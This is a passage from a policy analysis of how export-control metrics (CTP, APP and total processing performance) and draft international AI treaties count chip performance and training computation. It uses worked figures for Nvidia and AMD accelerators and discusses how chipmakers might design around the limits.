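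Officials could have required benchmarks for each computer instead. In 1988, a committee met to consider replacing the theoretical formula with measured tests, according to *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988). Bell also wanted the government to use one or two established benchmarks, chosen to suit what it was trying to control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, CTP and APP both relied on theoretical peaks because an export rating had to be a single number that was easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit. Fixed weights let the government account for typical benchmark results without testing every machine.

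### Rubin and Blackwell under both measures

CTP would rate a Rubin chip by its 4-bit speed. At a weight of 1, one PF equals a billion MTOPS. NVIDIA's dense ratings therefore give Rubin 4 × 0.5 = 2 billion MTOPS in BF16, 17.5 × 0.417 = 7.3 billion in FP8 and 35 × 0.375 = 13.1 billion in NVFP4. CTP takes the highest of these. (The calculation leaves out the discount for combining units, which would lower each figure by at most a quarter.)

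APP would exclude all three formats. Rubin's published FP64 rate is 33 trillion operations per second (33 TFLOP/s), so its APP would be 0.3 × 33 = 9.9 WT if officials treated it as a non-vector processor. The vector weight would triple that figure.

| Chip | Dense FP4 (PF) | CTP (billion MTOPS) | FP64 (TFLOP/s) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 9 | 3.4 | 37 | 11.1 |
| B300 | 13.5 | 5.1 | just over 1 | about 0.4 |
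| Rubin | 35 | 13.1 | 33 | 9.9 |

A Rubin counts as 3.9 B200s under CTP but 0.9 under APP. The weakness of APP is clearer with the B300, whose FP64 rate is so low that a quota measured in APP would allow about thirty B300s in place of one B200. Even a rack of 72 B300s, with a dense FP4 speed of about 1 exaFLOP/s, would have less than half the APP that now requires a licence for many destinations, although TPP covers such chips separately.

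APP also penalises chips designed for scientific work. Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built* puts the MI430X's native FP64 rate at up to 200 TFLOP/s. One MI430X would use as much of an APP quota as six Rubins, although AMD's main AI chip in the same series is the MI450X.

Emulation on low-precision units makes even the FP64 count uncertain. Counting Rubin's emulated rate of 200 TFLOP/s would raise its APP from 9.9 to 60 WT, equal to the MI430X's. Under the APP guide, exporters must count results at the rate the programmer sees, which seems to include emulated results, but the rating must not depend on software. *Ozaki scheme*, a web page, reports that the main family of emulation methods, which shares its name, needs a lot of extra memory, which is one reason AMD is less enthusiastic about these methods than Nvidia.

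CTP would count the low-precision operations that APP ignores, but it would give chipmakers a reason to remove narrow formats. Disabling FP4 on a B200 would lower its CTP from 3.4 to 1.9 billion MTOPS, so a maker could produce 1.8 times as many chips under the same quota. Customers who train in FP8 or BF16 would lose nothing. Disabling FP4 would not change the chip's TPP, which is the same in FP4 as in FP8.

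A manufacturer might also disable a format at the factory and sell customers the right to turn it on later. Under the APP rules, if only the manufacturer can raise a computer's performance, exporters rate the machine as shipped and recalculate its APP when the manufacturer unlocks more speed. A production quota could count the extra capacity against the manufacturer's quota at that point, but the regulator would have to find out about the upgrade.

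### The workloads behind the formulas

APP suited the work that worried US officials in 2006. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of an investigation into technology transfers to China, had concluded that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons applications. The 2006 notice described the machines it meant to control as those the Defense and Energy departments used for research and simulation. Such work relied on 64-bit arithmetic, so APP left out shorter operations, removing what the notice called the "inflation introduced by short word length operands".

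It is less clear which workload CTP was designed for. CTP covered logical and whole-number operations as well as floating point, so it suited a wider range of uses. Bell mentioned weapons calculations, real-time control and code-breaking as uses the government might want to limit. That breadth became a disadvantage once cheap processors could do operations on short words quickly and officials were mainly concerned about scientific simulation.

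The 2006 objection to short operations resembles today's objection to FP4 ratings, but excluding those operations wouldn't work for AI. For models like DeepSeek-V3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, a rule that ignored 8-bit and 4-bit operations would miss most of the work it was supposed to measure. A quota for AI chips has to weight short operations by how much they are worth, as CTP was meant to do.

Neither formula readily shows how a chip quota should count low-precision operations. CTP gives a 4-bit operation three-quarters of the weight of a 16-bit one because its straight-line formula is being extended to word lengths far below those of the machines officials were rating. The CTP instructions describe floating-point numbers as typically 32 or 64 bits long. Nothing in the 2006 notice suggests that anyone chose the 4-bit weight by studying what 4-bit arithmetic could do.

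The APP guide anticipated that servers would gain specialised coprocessors, but not that these would mainly use short numbers. It ends with a hypothetical server in which one added chip has 64 arithmetic engines and supplies nearly 90% of the machine's APP. Every engine in the example does 64-bit arithmetic.

### Changing limits and changing formulas

The limits became outdated faster than the formulas. According to the 2006 notice, national-security controls began at a CTP of 260 MTOPS until 1998, when the threshold rose to 2,000. By the last years of CTP, exporters had to report licensed shipments to certain countries only if the computer exceeded 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. A single Rubin would have a CTP about 69,000 times that reporting threshold.

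The APP limit has also risen, from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 70 WT in March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) attributes the latest increase, from 29 WT, to ordinary database servers with 32 processors, which were about to reach the old limit. The member states expected the new limit to last only a few years. APP is still in use. Licence applications for computers must state it, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, and Intel publishes APP values for its processors.

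An export limit on single machines catches more ordinary products every year as chips get faster. A production quota that caps total capacity wouldn't need to rise for that reason, because the industry could stay within it by making fewer, faster chips. But the 2023 rule also cited growing demand for servers in banking, healthcare and other industries, and chipmakers could make the same argument for a larger quota.

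Changing the formula would be harder than changing the limit. When the United States moved to APP, it converted several smaller limits by finding a chip at the old CTP limit, calculating its APP and rounding up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the rating of an Intel 386 processor, became 0.00001 WT. If a regulator converted a quota this way, the result would depend heavily on which chip it chose. Converting a CTP quota to APP using the B200 would make the new quota about 40 times as large as using the B300.

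## The US measure of total processing performance

US export controls now rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). Under TPP, a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one, compared with three quarters as much under CTP. In effect, officials have returned to counting bits per second, as they did until 1991.

The Commerce Department first used this kind of measure to decide which chips need an export licence. In 2025 it wrote a rule that capped the total TPP each country could import. That rule, which the department never enforced, is the closest precedent for a performance-weighted quota.

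### The formula

Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gives the formula in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the US control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it to match chipmakers' data sheets, which count each step as two operations. An exporter therefore only has to multiply the advertised rate by the bit width. The H100's dense BF16 rating is 0.99 PF, or 990 trillion operations per second, so its total processing performance is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Its FP8 rating gives the same result.

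The notes define the bit length as "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation". As under CTP, the bit length is therefore that of the wider input, regardless of the width of the running total. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores, so a quota measured in TPP would count every die in a package.

The table applies the formula to the rates that Tom's Hardware lists for Rubin.

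| Format | Dense rate (trillion operations per second) | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |
| FP8 | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |
| FP6 | 17,500 | 6 | 105,000 |
| BF16 | 4,000 | 16 | 64,000 |
| FP32 | 130 | 32 | 4,160 |
| FP64 | 33 | 64 | 2,112 |
| INT8 | 250 | 8 | 2,000 |

When formats give different scores, the highest one counts, so Rubin's TPP is 140,000. This protects the measure against formats that a chipmaker has slowed down, such as INT8 on Rubin.

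The notes also require exporters to use the dense rate if a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices. Without this rule, Rubin's 50 PF sparse rating would raise its TPP to 200,000, because another note requires exporters to assume the highest rate the manufacturer claims. The same note requires that rate to be the theoretical maximum. Under a quota, this requirement would prevent a maker from lowering a chip's score by advertising a lower speed.

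Shared scale factors and mixed inputs could still cause disputes. Counting NVFP4's shared scale factors would bring each number to 4.5 bits and Rubin's score to 157,500. The notes don't mention shared scales, but 4 bits is the more natural reading, since the scales are not inputs to the multiplication. For mixed inputs, DeepSeek considers an efficiency gain possible when multiplying FP4 by FP8. If a future chip turned that gain into a third more speed, its TPP could rise by a third, because the wider input sets the bit length.

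### How one fast format raises the score

On some newer chips, speed no longer doubles each time the bit width halves, so the score depends on the format. The next table gives the score in each format, with the highest in the last column.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP6 | FP4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | none | none | 15,840 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
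| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| MI355X | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,600 | 40,400 | 60,600 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 105,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The B300's faster FP4 mode raises its TPP to 1.5 times the B200's, although a developer who trains in FP8 gains nothing from it.

AMD rates its MI355X at about 10.1 PF in both 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic, 5 PF in FP8 and 2.5 PF in BF16. Since 6-bit operations run as fast as 4-bit ones but count 1.5 times as much toward TPP, the chip's TPP depends on its FP6 rate, even though none of the large models described so far used FP6. Nvidia's chips run FP6 only at their FP8 speed, so FP6 never determines their TPP.

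Under a production quota, AMD would have a strong reason to slow FP6. If the MI355X ran FP6 at its FP8 speed, its TPP would fall from 60,600 to 40,400, and AMD could make 1.5 times as many chips. Few customers would notice. Nvidia could also make 1.5 times as many B300s by slowing FP4 to the B200's rate, but this would hurt customers who serve models in FP4. Removing FP4 from Rubin would not let Nvidia make more chips, because FP8 gives the same TPP.

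A quota could avoid the FP6 problem by listing the formats that count. The regulator would then have to update the list as new formats came into use, whereas the existing rule covers them automatically.

### Export limits and the chips designed around them

The first version of entry 3A090, from October 2022, required a licence only for chips that both scored 4,800 or more on a similar formula and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on the A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's full speed in BF16 and FP8, so its score was more than three times the limit.

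The 2023 rule dropped the condition on link speed. It also replaced four paragraphs of the entry with shorter ones to simplify the calculations. The bureau disputed one commenter's complaint that only a small group of experts could fully understand the earlier rule.

The new version added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips, count towards the area. Part (a) of the entry contains the stricter controls.

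| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| (a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| (b) | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| (b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The performance density test makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a large chip into small ones. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.5. If it were split into four equal chips, each would score 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would still be 19.5. If it were split into ten, each would score 1,584 and need no licence. A production quota that adds up the TPP of every chip, however low its score, needs no density test.

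Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, shows how closely a maker can design to such limits. Its dense BF16 rating of 148 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. The density rule favors chips that have little computing power on a large die. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's, with much of the computing power disabled, so its density is 2.9, under the limit of 3.2.

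The RTX 4090D, a gaming card, falls outside the entry for a different reason. The original RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285. For the Chinese version, Nvidia disabled about a ninth of the processing cores, which lowered the TPP to about 4,700. Its density is still about 7.7, well above the 5.92 threshold, but the entry exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. A production quota with a similar exemption would give makers a reason to sell AI chips as gaming cards.

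### What TPP leaves out

TPP covers only arithmetic. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but better memory, and its links to other chips are equally fast.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The roofline calculation shows where this matters. Suppose that both chips decode with 8-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, and that reading the weights is the only memory traffic. In an ordinary layer, each byte read supports two operations per token:

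1. With a few tokens at a time, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is 1.2 times as fast as the H100.
2. At about 37 tokens, the H20 reaches its peak of 296 trillion operations per second.
3. At about 44 tokens, the H100 catches up.
4. At about 300 tokens, the H100 reaches its own peak and is 6.7 times as fast.

TPP therefore describes the difference between the two chips well for training and for reading long prompts, but it ranks them in the wrong order for generating text in small batches.

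Selling such chips became a substantial business. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reported that Nvidia kept raising its production targets for the H20, although the chip sold at lower prices and margins than the restricted H200 and B200.

The US government gradually added memory to its controls. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. A January 2025 rule directed officials reviewing certain chip exports to check whether a chip's memory bandwidth exceeds 1,000 GB/s. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of some companies' AI chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's summary, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The restricted chips included the H20.

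### TPP as a quota in the 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, extended TPP from a test for single chips to a limit on the combined performance of the chips a country could buy. It left the US and 18 close allies and partners largely free to buy chips and kept strict controls on China and other countries under arms embargoes. Each remaining country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The bureau could double the allocation for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

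The rule also let a single buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) treats the ultimate parent company that owns the chips as the buyer and counts shipments from every exporter towards its total, so splitting an order between sellers or subsidiaries doesn't create a second allowance.

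The next table shows how many chips each limit allows and the combined dense speed, in exaFLOP/s, of a full country allocation.

| Chip | Chips per buyer per year | Chips per country | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,698 | 49,900 | 49 | 99 | none |
| B200 | 747 | 21,900 | 49 | 99 | 198 |
| B300 | 498 | 14,600 | 33 | 66 | 198 |
| MI355X | 444 | 13,000 | 33 | 65 | 132 |
| Rubin | 192 | 5,600 | 23 | 99 | 198 |

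For FP8 training, the allocation gives the same capacity in H100s, B200s and Rubins. A country that chose B300s would get a third less, because their extra FP4 speed uses up part of the allocation. The MI355X does badly in every format in the table because of its FP6 rating. For BF16 training, Rubins would provide less than half as much capacity as H100s. TPP therefore compares chips fairly only in the formats that set their scores.

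The bureau seems to have chosen its limits in H100s and then converted them to TPP. With a BF16 rating of 989 trillion operations per second, an H100 scores 15,824 TPP. The buyer's allowance is almost exactly 1,700 H100s, and the country allocation is close to 50,000. Approved data-centre companies from countries outside the allied group had separate limits in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (320,000 H100s) in 2027. The bureau meant these limits to be about a year behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

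TrendForce, citing the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the caps may effectively shrink as hardware improves. The permitted number of operations in any one format stays the same, but the caps allow fewer chips, and a country's share of the world's growing capacity falls. Nvidia offers a design for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubins, which would have a total TPP of 5.6 billion. That is seven times a country's allocation for all three years and more than an approved company's 2027 limit for one country.

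The licence-free amount was riskier than a comparison with such a data centre suggests. The bureau described it as well below what the most advanced models require, but the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, only a fifth more than one buyer's allowance for one year. At the same speed per chip, the 1,698 H100s covered by that allowance could have pretrained DeepSeek-V3 in about 65 days instead of 54. TPP doesn't measure how efficiently developers use the chips, so the same amount of TPP can train better models as their efficiency improves.

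The allocations would also have covered only chips in part (a) of entry 3A090, so a country could have imported any number of H20s without using up its allocation. About 6.7 H20s match an H100's TPP, and together they have eight times its memory bandwidth. A production quota with a minimum score would have the same gap, and chipmakers would have a much stronger reason to exploit it, because staying below the minimum would free them from the quota altogether.

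The country allocation limited installed chips, whereas a production quota would limit new ones. Chips that failed or left the country stopped counting toward the allocation, so a country at its limit could replace them. Under a production quota, every replacement would use up part of that year's total. The quota would leave out chips made before it began, just as the 2025 rule left out chips exported before January 2025.

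Critics also objected to giving every country the same amount. An article in the National Law Review predicted that giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allocation would make compliance a nightmare for both the bureau and companies. That objection concerns how a regulator divides a total between countries, so it would apply equally to a quota counted in any other unit.

### The rule's legal status

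In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined that announcement a year later and said in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remains legally in effect until the department formally rescinds it.

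That process has been slow. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the bureau sent the White House a final rule for review in February 2026 that would have rescinded parts of the 2025 framework, then withdrew it on 13 March. Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that the bureau planned to complete the rescission by the end of September. Meanwhile, the allocations have stayed in the regulations without limiting anyone's purchases, so there is no evidence of how chipmakers or buyers would have responded to them.

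The older licence requirements based on TPP are still in force. The bureau has also begun to relax controls for individual countries. In July 2026, for example, it issued a rule that treats the United Arab Emirates more favourably.

### The January 2026 rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would deny licences to sell some advanced chips to China. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, provided the exporter meets further conditions.

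| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | no |

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the government's limits. In this rule, officials appear to have based the limits on existing chips. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X's TPP is less than 1% below the limit.

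The memory limit fills the gap that the H20 exposed. The bureau defined it to cover the bandwidth to all of a chip's memory, whether or not the memory shares a package with the processor. Traffic counts as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, so a maker can't exclude any of it from both.

Because the measure takes the highest score over all formats, a future chip's FP4 speed could decide whether it qualifies. A chip with half of a B300's circuits would score 18,000 in BF16 and FP8 but 27,000 in FP4, and would have a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s. Slowing its FP4 mode by a little over a fifth would bring it under both limits without affecting FP8 training.

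Other parts of the rule would make it hard to sell such a chip only in China. According to the rule's summary, it covers chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. The exporter's certification doesn't repeat that condition, but it limits exports to China and Macau to half of US shipments, so a chip with no US customers has no allowance.

### How the 50% limit works

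The rule describes the 50% limit in two ways. Its introduction compares the amount of a product shipped to China and Macau with the amount shipped to US customers. The certification, which is part of the regulation, compares aggregate TPP, counting US shipments from when the product first went on sale in the US until the application date.

For a single product, the two versions give the same result. If US customers have received one million chips with a TPP of 15,840 each, half of the aggregate TPP is 7.92 billion, which equals 500,000 chips. The chip's TPP cancels out, so the weighting of its number formats does not affect the result.

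The versions would differ if one application could pool several products, which the certification doesn't clearly rule out. Suppose that a company has sold 100,000 fast chips with a TPP of 20,000 and 200,000 slow chips with a TPP of 10,000 in the United States. The limits for China would be:

| Way of counting | Most fast chips the company could export |
|---|---|
| Each product separately | 50,000 |
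| Both products pooled, by TPP | 100,000 |
| Both products pooled, by number of chips | 150,000 |

Pooling would let the company fill the whole allowance with its faster chip. Counting by TPP limits this problem, because each fast chip uses as much of the allowance as two slow ones.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85% of them to US customers. China could therefore buy up to 850,000. Their combined TPP would be 13.5 billion, 17 times what the 2025 rule allocated to a country such as India. CNAS estimates that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s in total if the administration also approved the H100 and the other chips the rule makes eligible.

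This limit rises whenever US customers buy more of the same chip, unlike a quota with a fixed total. CNAS expects little growth for the H200, since US buyers have moved on to newer products. But if the government later raised the TPP limit to include Blackwell chips, the allowance would grow with their US sales without any change to the 50% figure.

CNAS also doubts that the limit would constrain exports. It describes the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the threshold. It considers several other conditions nearly unenforceable, including the promise that exports to China won't delay US orders. China may also not use its full allowance. CNAS cites reports that Chinese customs officials told agents not to let H200s in, while the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary.

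### Laboratory tests

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of its links. The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.

TPP is a theoretical peak, however, and a laboratory can only measure the speed a chip reaches. In Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's tests, the B200's tensor cores ran at 86% of Nvidia's dense rating. If other chips behave similarly, one with a true TPP of 24,400 could test at just under 21,000. So the laboratory would also have to check the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed, and make sure the maker hadn't temporarily disabled some of the chip's capacity.

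A production quota could use the same kind of test with less effort. The regulator would need to establish each model's TPP only once, with access to its design, and could then test samples from the factory to confirm that they match. Finding chips that the factory never reported would be harder.

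## H100-equivalents in a draft treaty

TPP also appears in a proposal for an international agreement. Scher and colleagues, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the example text in November 2025. The agreement would stop every country from developing artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until the catastrophic risks are under control. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and monitor nearly all AI chips.

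The exception is small clusters. An owner could keep chips outside the monitored facilities if their combined capacity was no more than 16 H100-equivalents.

### One unit with two definitions

*Article II* of the version of the agreement on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, defines an H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one H100, or 990 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in FP16 and a TPP of 15,840 without sparsity. Scher and colleagues' own version gives 989 and 15,824. They chose the unit because they consider speed the most relevant property of a chip, and because the H100 was already a common yardstick.

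The 16-bit rating and TPP describe the same capacity for an H100 but not for Rubin, whose speed more than doubles from BF16 to FP8. Rubin counts as 4,000/990 = 4.0 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit rating but 140,000/15,840 = 8.8 by its TPP.

| Chip | Units by 16-bit rate | Units by TPP | Unmonitored chips by 16-bit rate | Unmonitored chips by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 107 | 107 |
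| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 | 16 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7 | 7 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 7 | 4 |
| MI355X | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 3 | 1 |

For clusters, the draft adds up the TPP of the chips, so the limit is 16 × 15,840 = 253,440. An owner could therefore keep one Rubin unmonitored, but not two, which would have a combined TPP of 280,000. If the draft counted chips by their 16-bit rate, an owner could keep three unmonitored.

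The draft also gives the cluster limit as 15,840 TFLOP/s, without naming a format. (This equals the TPP of one H100 only by coincidence, because the cluster has 16 chips and TPP multiplies the FP16 rate by 16 bits.) An inspector who compared that number with FP8 ratings would find that a single Rubin exceeds the limit, but so do nine H100s. The drafters clearly meant the 16-bit rate, and the draft should specify it.

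Even with a clear definition, a single chip would soon exceed a limit of 253,440 TPP. Nvidia's planned four-die version of Rubin has twice the headline FP4 rating of the current version. If its dense rating also doubles, its TPP will be 280,000, and nobody could own even one without monitoring.

The limit would also cover cheaper systems over time. The drafters chose 16 units partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. At that price, a TPP of 253,440 costs about $180,000, not counting the rest of the server. Epoch AI also found that performance per dollar had been growing about 49% a year.

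A TPP limit also fails to restrict memory, as the H20 row shows. A cluster of 107 H20s would stay within the limit but have more than 10,000 GB of memory, eight times as much as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues' version also requires monitoring for clusters with more than 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. Its slightly lower TPP limit alone would allow an unmonitored cluster of 106 H20s, and the memory limit reduces that to 13.

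### Counting a training run

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23. A developer counts a run's operations both in the format used and as their FP16 equivalent, and reports "whichever is higher".

The draft doesn't explain how to convert operations to FP16. If the conversion follows bit width, as in TPP, one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones and counts as two. One 4-bit operation equals only a quarter of a 16-bit one, but the developer must use the higher total, so it counts as one. For a run in a single format:

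counted FLOP = operations × the larger of 1 and (bit width / 16)

The draft therefore weights chips by bit width but gives training runs no discount for using fewer than 16 bits.

The next table shows the effect on three models described earlier. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the ban starts at 1. The table assumes that DeepSeek-V3 did 89% of its operations in FP8 and that the Nemotron models did 85% of theirs in NVFP4, with the rest in BF16.

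| Model | Each operation counted once | Converted to 16 bits by width |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The draft would ban all three runs. If it took bit width into account for training, as it does for chips, the Nemotron 3 Super run would be legal.

The evidence on 4-bit training supports the draft's rule over a conversion by bit width. If a developer training mostly in NVFP4 needs 47% more computation to match a BF16 model, as estimated earlier, an average operation in that run is worth about 1/1.47 = 0.68 of a BF16 operation. The draft's rule counts it as a full operation, which overstates its value by about half. A bit-width conversion would count the average operation in the Nemotron runs as 0.36, a little over half its estimated value. Overcounting is the safer error for a rule meant to prevent dangerous training.

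Taking the higher total also prevents developers from hiding work in narrow formats. If a developer emulated each BF16 multiplication with four in FP8, the rule would count all four. But sparsity may lower the count, because the definition refers to "the number of mathematical operations done". A developer whose run skipped half of its multiplications could claim not to have done them.

### Training time on an unmonitored cluster

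The limits on clusters and training runs are meant to work together. Someone with a permitted cluster could secretly start a banned training run, but it should take too long to be practical. If Anyone Builds It estimates that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, if they train in FP8 at 50% utilisation:

1. Each H100 has a dense FP8 rating of 1.98 PF, so 16 of them have 31.7 PF.
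2. At 50% utilisation, they deliver 15.8 PF, or 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.
3. Dividing 10^22 by that speed gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
4. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 100 times as long, or 730 days.

A group of Rubins with the same total TPP could finish in half the time by training in FP4. Dividing their TPP of 253,440 by 4 bits gives 63,360 TFLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, the chips would deliver 31,680 TFLOP/s and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 32 million seconds, or one year.

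That cluster would consist of 1.8 Rubins, which nobody can buy. The table repeats the calculation for whole chips.

| Cluster | Format | Dense rating (PF) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | FP8 | 31.7 | 7.3 days | 2.0 years |
| 7 B200s | FP8 | 31.5 | 7.3 days | 2.0 years |
| 7 B200s | FP4 | 63 | 3.7 days | 1.0 year |
| 1 Rubin | NVFP4 | 35 | 6.6 days | 1.8 years |
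| 3 Rubins | NVFP4 | 105 | 2.2 days | 0.6 years |

Seven B200s are within the limit by either definition, and they too can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the shortcut doesn't depend on Rubin's unusual ratings. The three Rubins, which only the 16-bit definition would allow, need about seven months. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10^23 FLOP, which the seven B200s would reach in about 37 days, compared with 73 days for the H100s.

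These times depend on two doubtful assumptions, that chips reach 50% utilisation in FP4 and that FP4 operations are as useful as FP8 ones. If FP4 made training only 1.15 times as fast as FP8, as in Lambda's test, the seven B200s would need about 1.7 years instead of one. The resulting model would probably also be slightly worse than one trained with the same number of FP8 operations. One year is therefore the shortest plausible time for the B200s, and a secret project would be unlikely to achieve it soon.

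MIRI's other uncertainties are at least as large as this factor of two. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, less than eight months of improvements in algorithms and data would save as much time as a perfect doubling of speed from FP4. MIRI also acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities. The draft would let a technical body adjust the thresholds and the cluster limit as circumstances change.

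If the coalition wanted the same two-year delay in every format, it could limit operations per second instead of TPP. Each chip would be rated in the fastest format suitable for training, and the limit would be the 31.7 PF that 16 H100s reach in FP8. If FP4 counted as suitable, an owner could keep three B200s unmonitored, but a single Rubin would exceed the limit. The drafters would then have to inspect anyone with even one new chip, and they already expect enforcement to be difficult for clusters of fewer than 100. A TPP limit is more lenient towards such owners, but the length of the delay depends on the format they train in.

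### An earlier treaty based on 32-bit operations

A draft treaty from 2023 set the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but defined a FLOP as a single-precision (32-bit) operation. It gives no reason for this choice and no conversion for other formats. Single precision may have seemed the natural standard, since developers had long used it for neural networks, but 16-bit training was already common by 2023.

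Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the work in a modern training run, because the multiplications take 16-bit or narrower inputs. Chips do many of the additions in FP32, and a regulator could try to count only the additions, but would then have to know how each chip adds up its products. This is often undocumented, as DeepSeek's problem with the H800 showed.

Converting by bit width would be more workable but very lenient. It would halve the figures in the right-hand column of the earlier table of training runs, because a 32-bit operation would count as two 16-bit ones. DeepSeek-V3 would then be almost exactly at the limit and Nemotron 3 Super at about a third of it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, DeepSeek-V3 is well over the limit, so two treaties with the same headline limit could allow very different models.

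The 2023 draft describes its thresholds as imperfect proxies and requires member states to review the ceiling at least once a year. They could correct the definition during a review, but that would reopen the question of how much training the treaty allows.

### Training computation in European law

The European Union also regulates models by training FLOP, but it imposes disclosure and safety duties instead of a ban. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as one test of whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose this figure because training such a model typically takes about that much computation.

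The Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. On a plain reading, a 4-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 32-bit one. The rule in Scher and colleagues' draft differs only for formats wider than 16 bits, which it counts more heavily.

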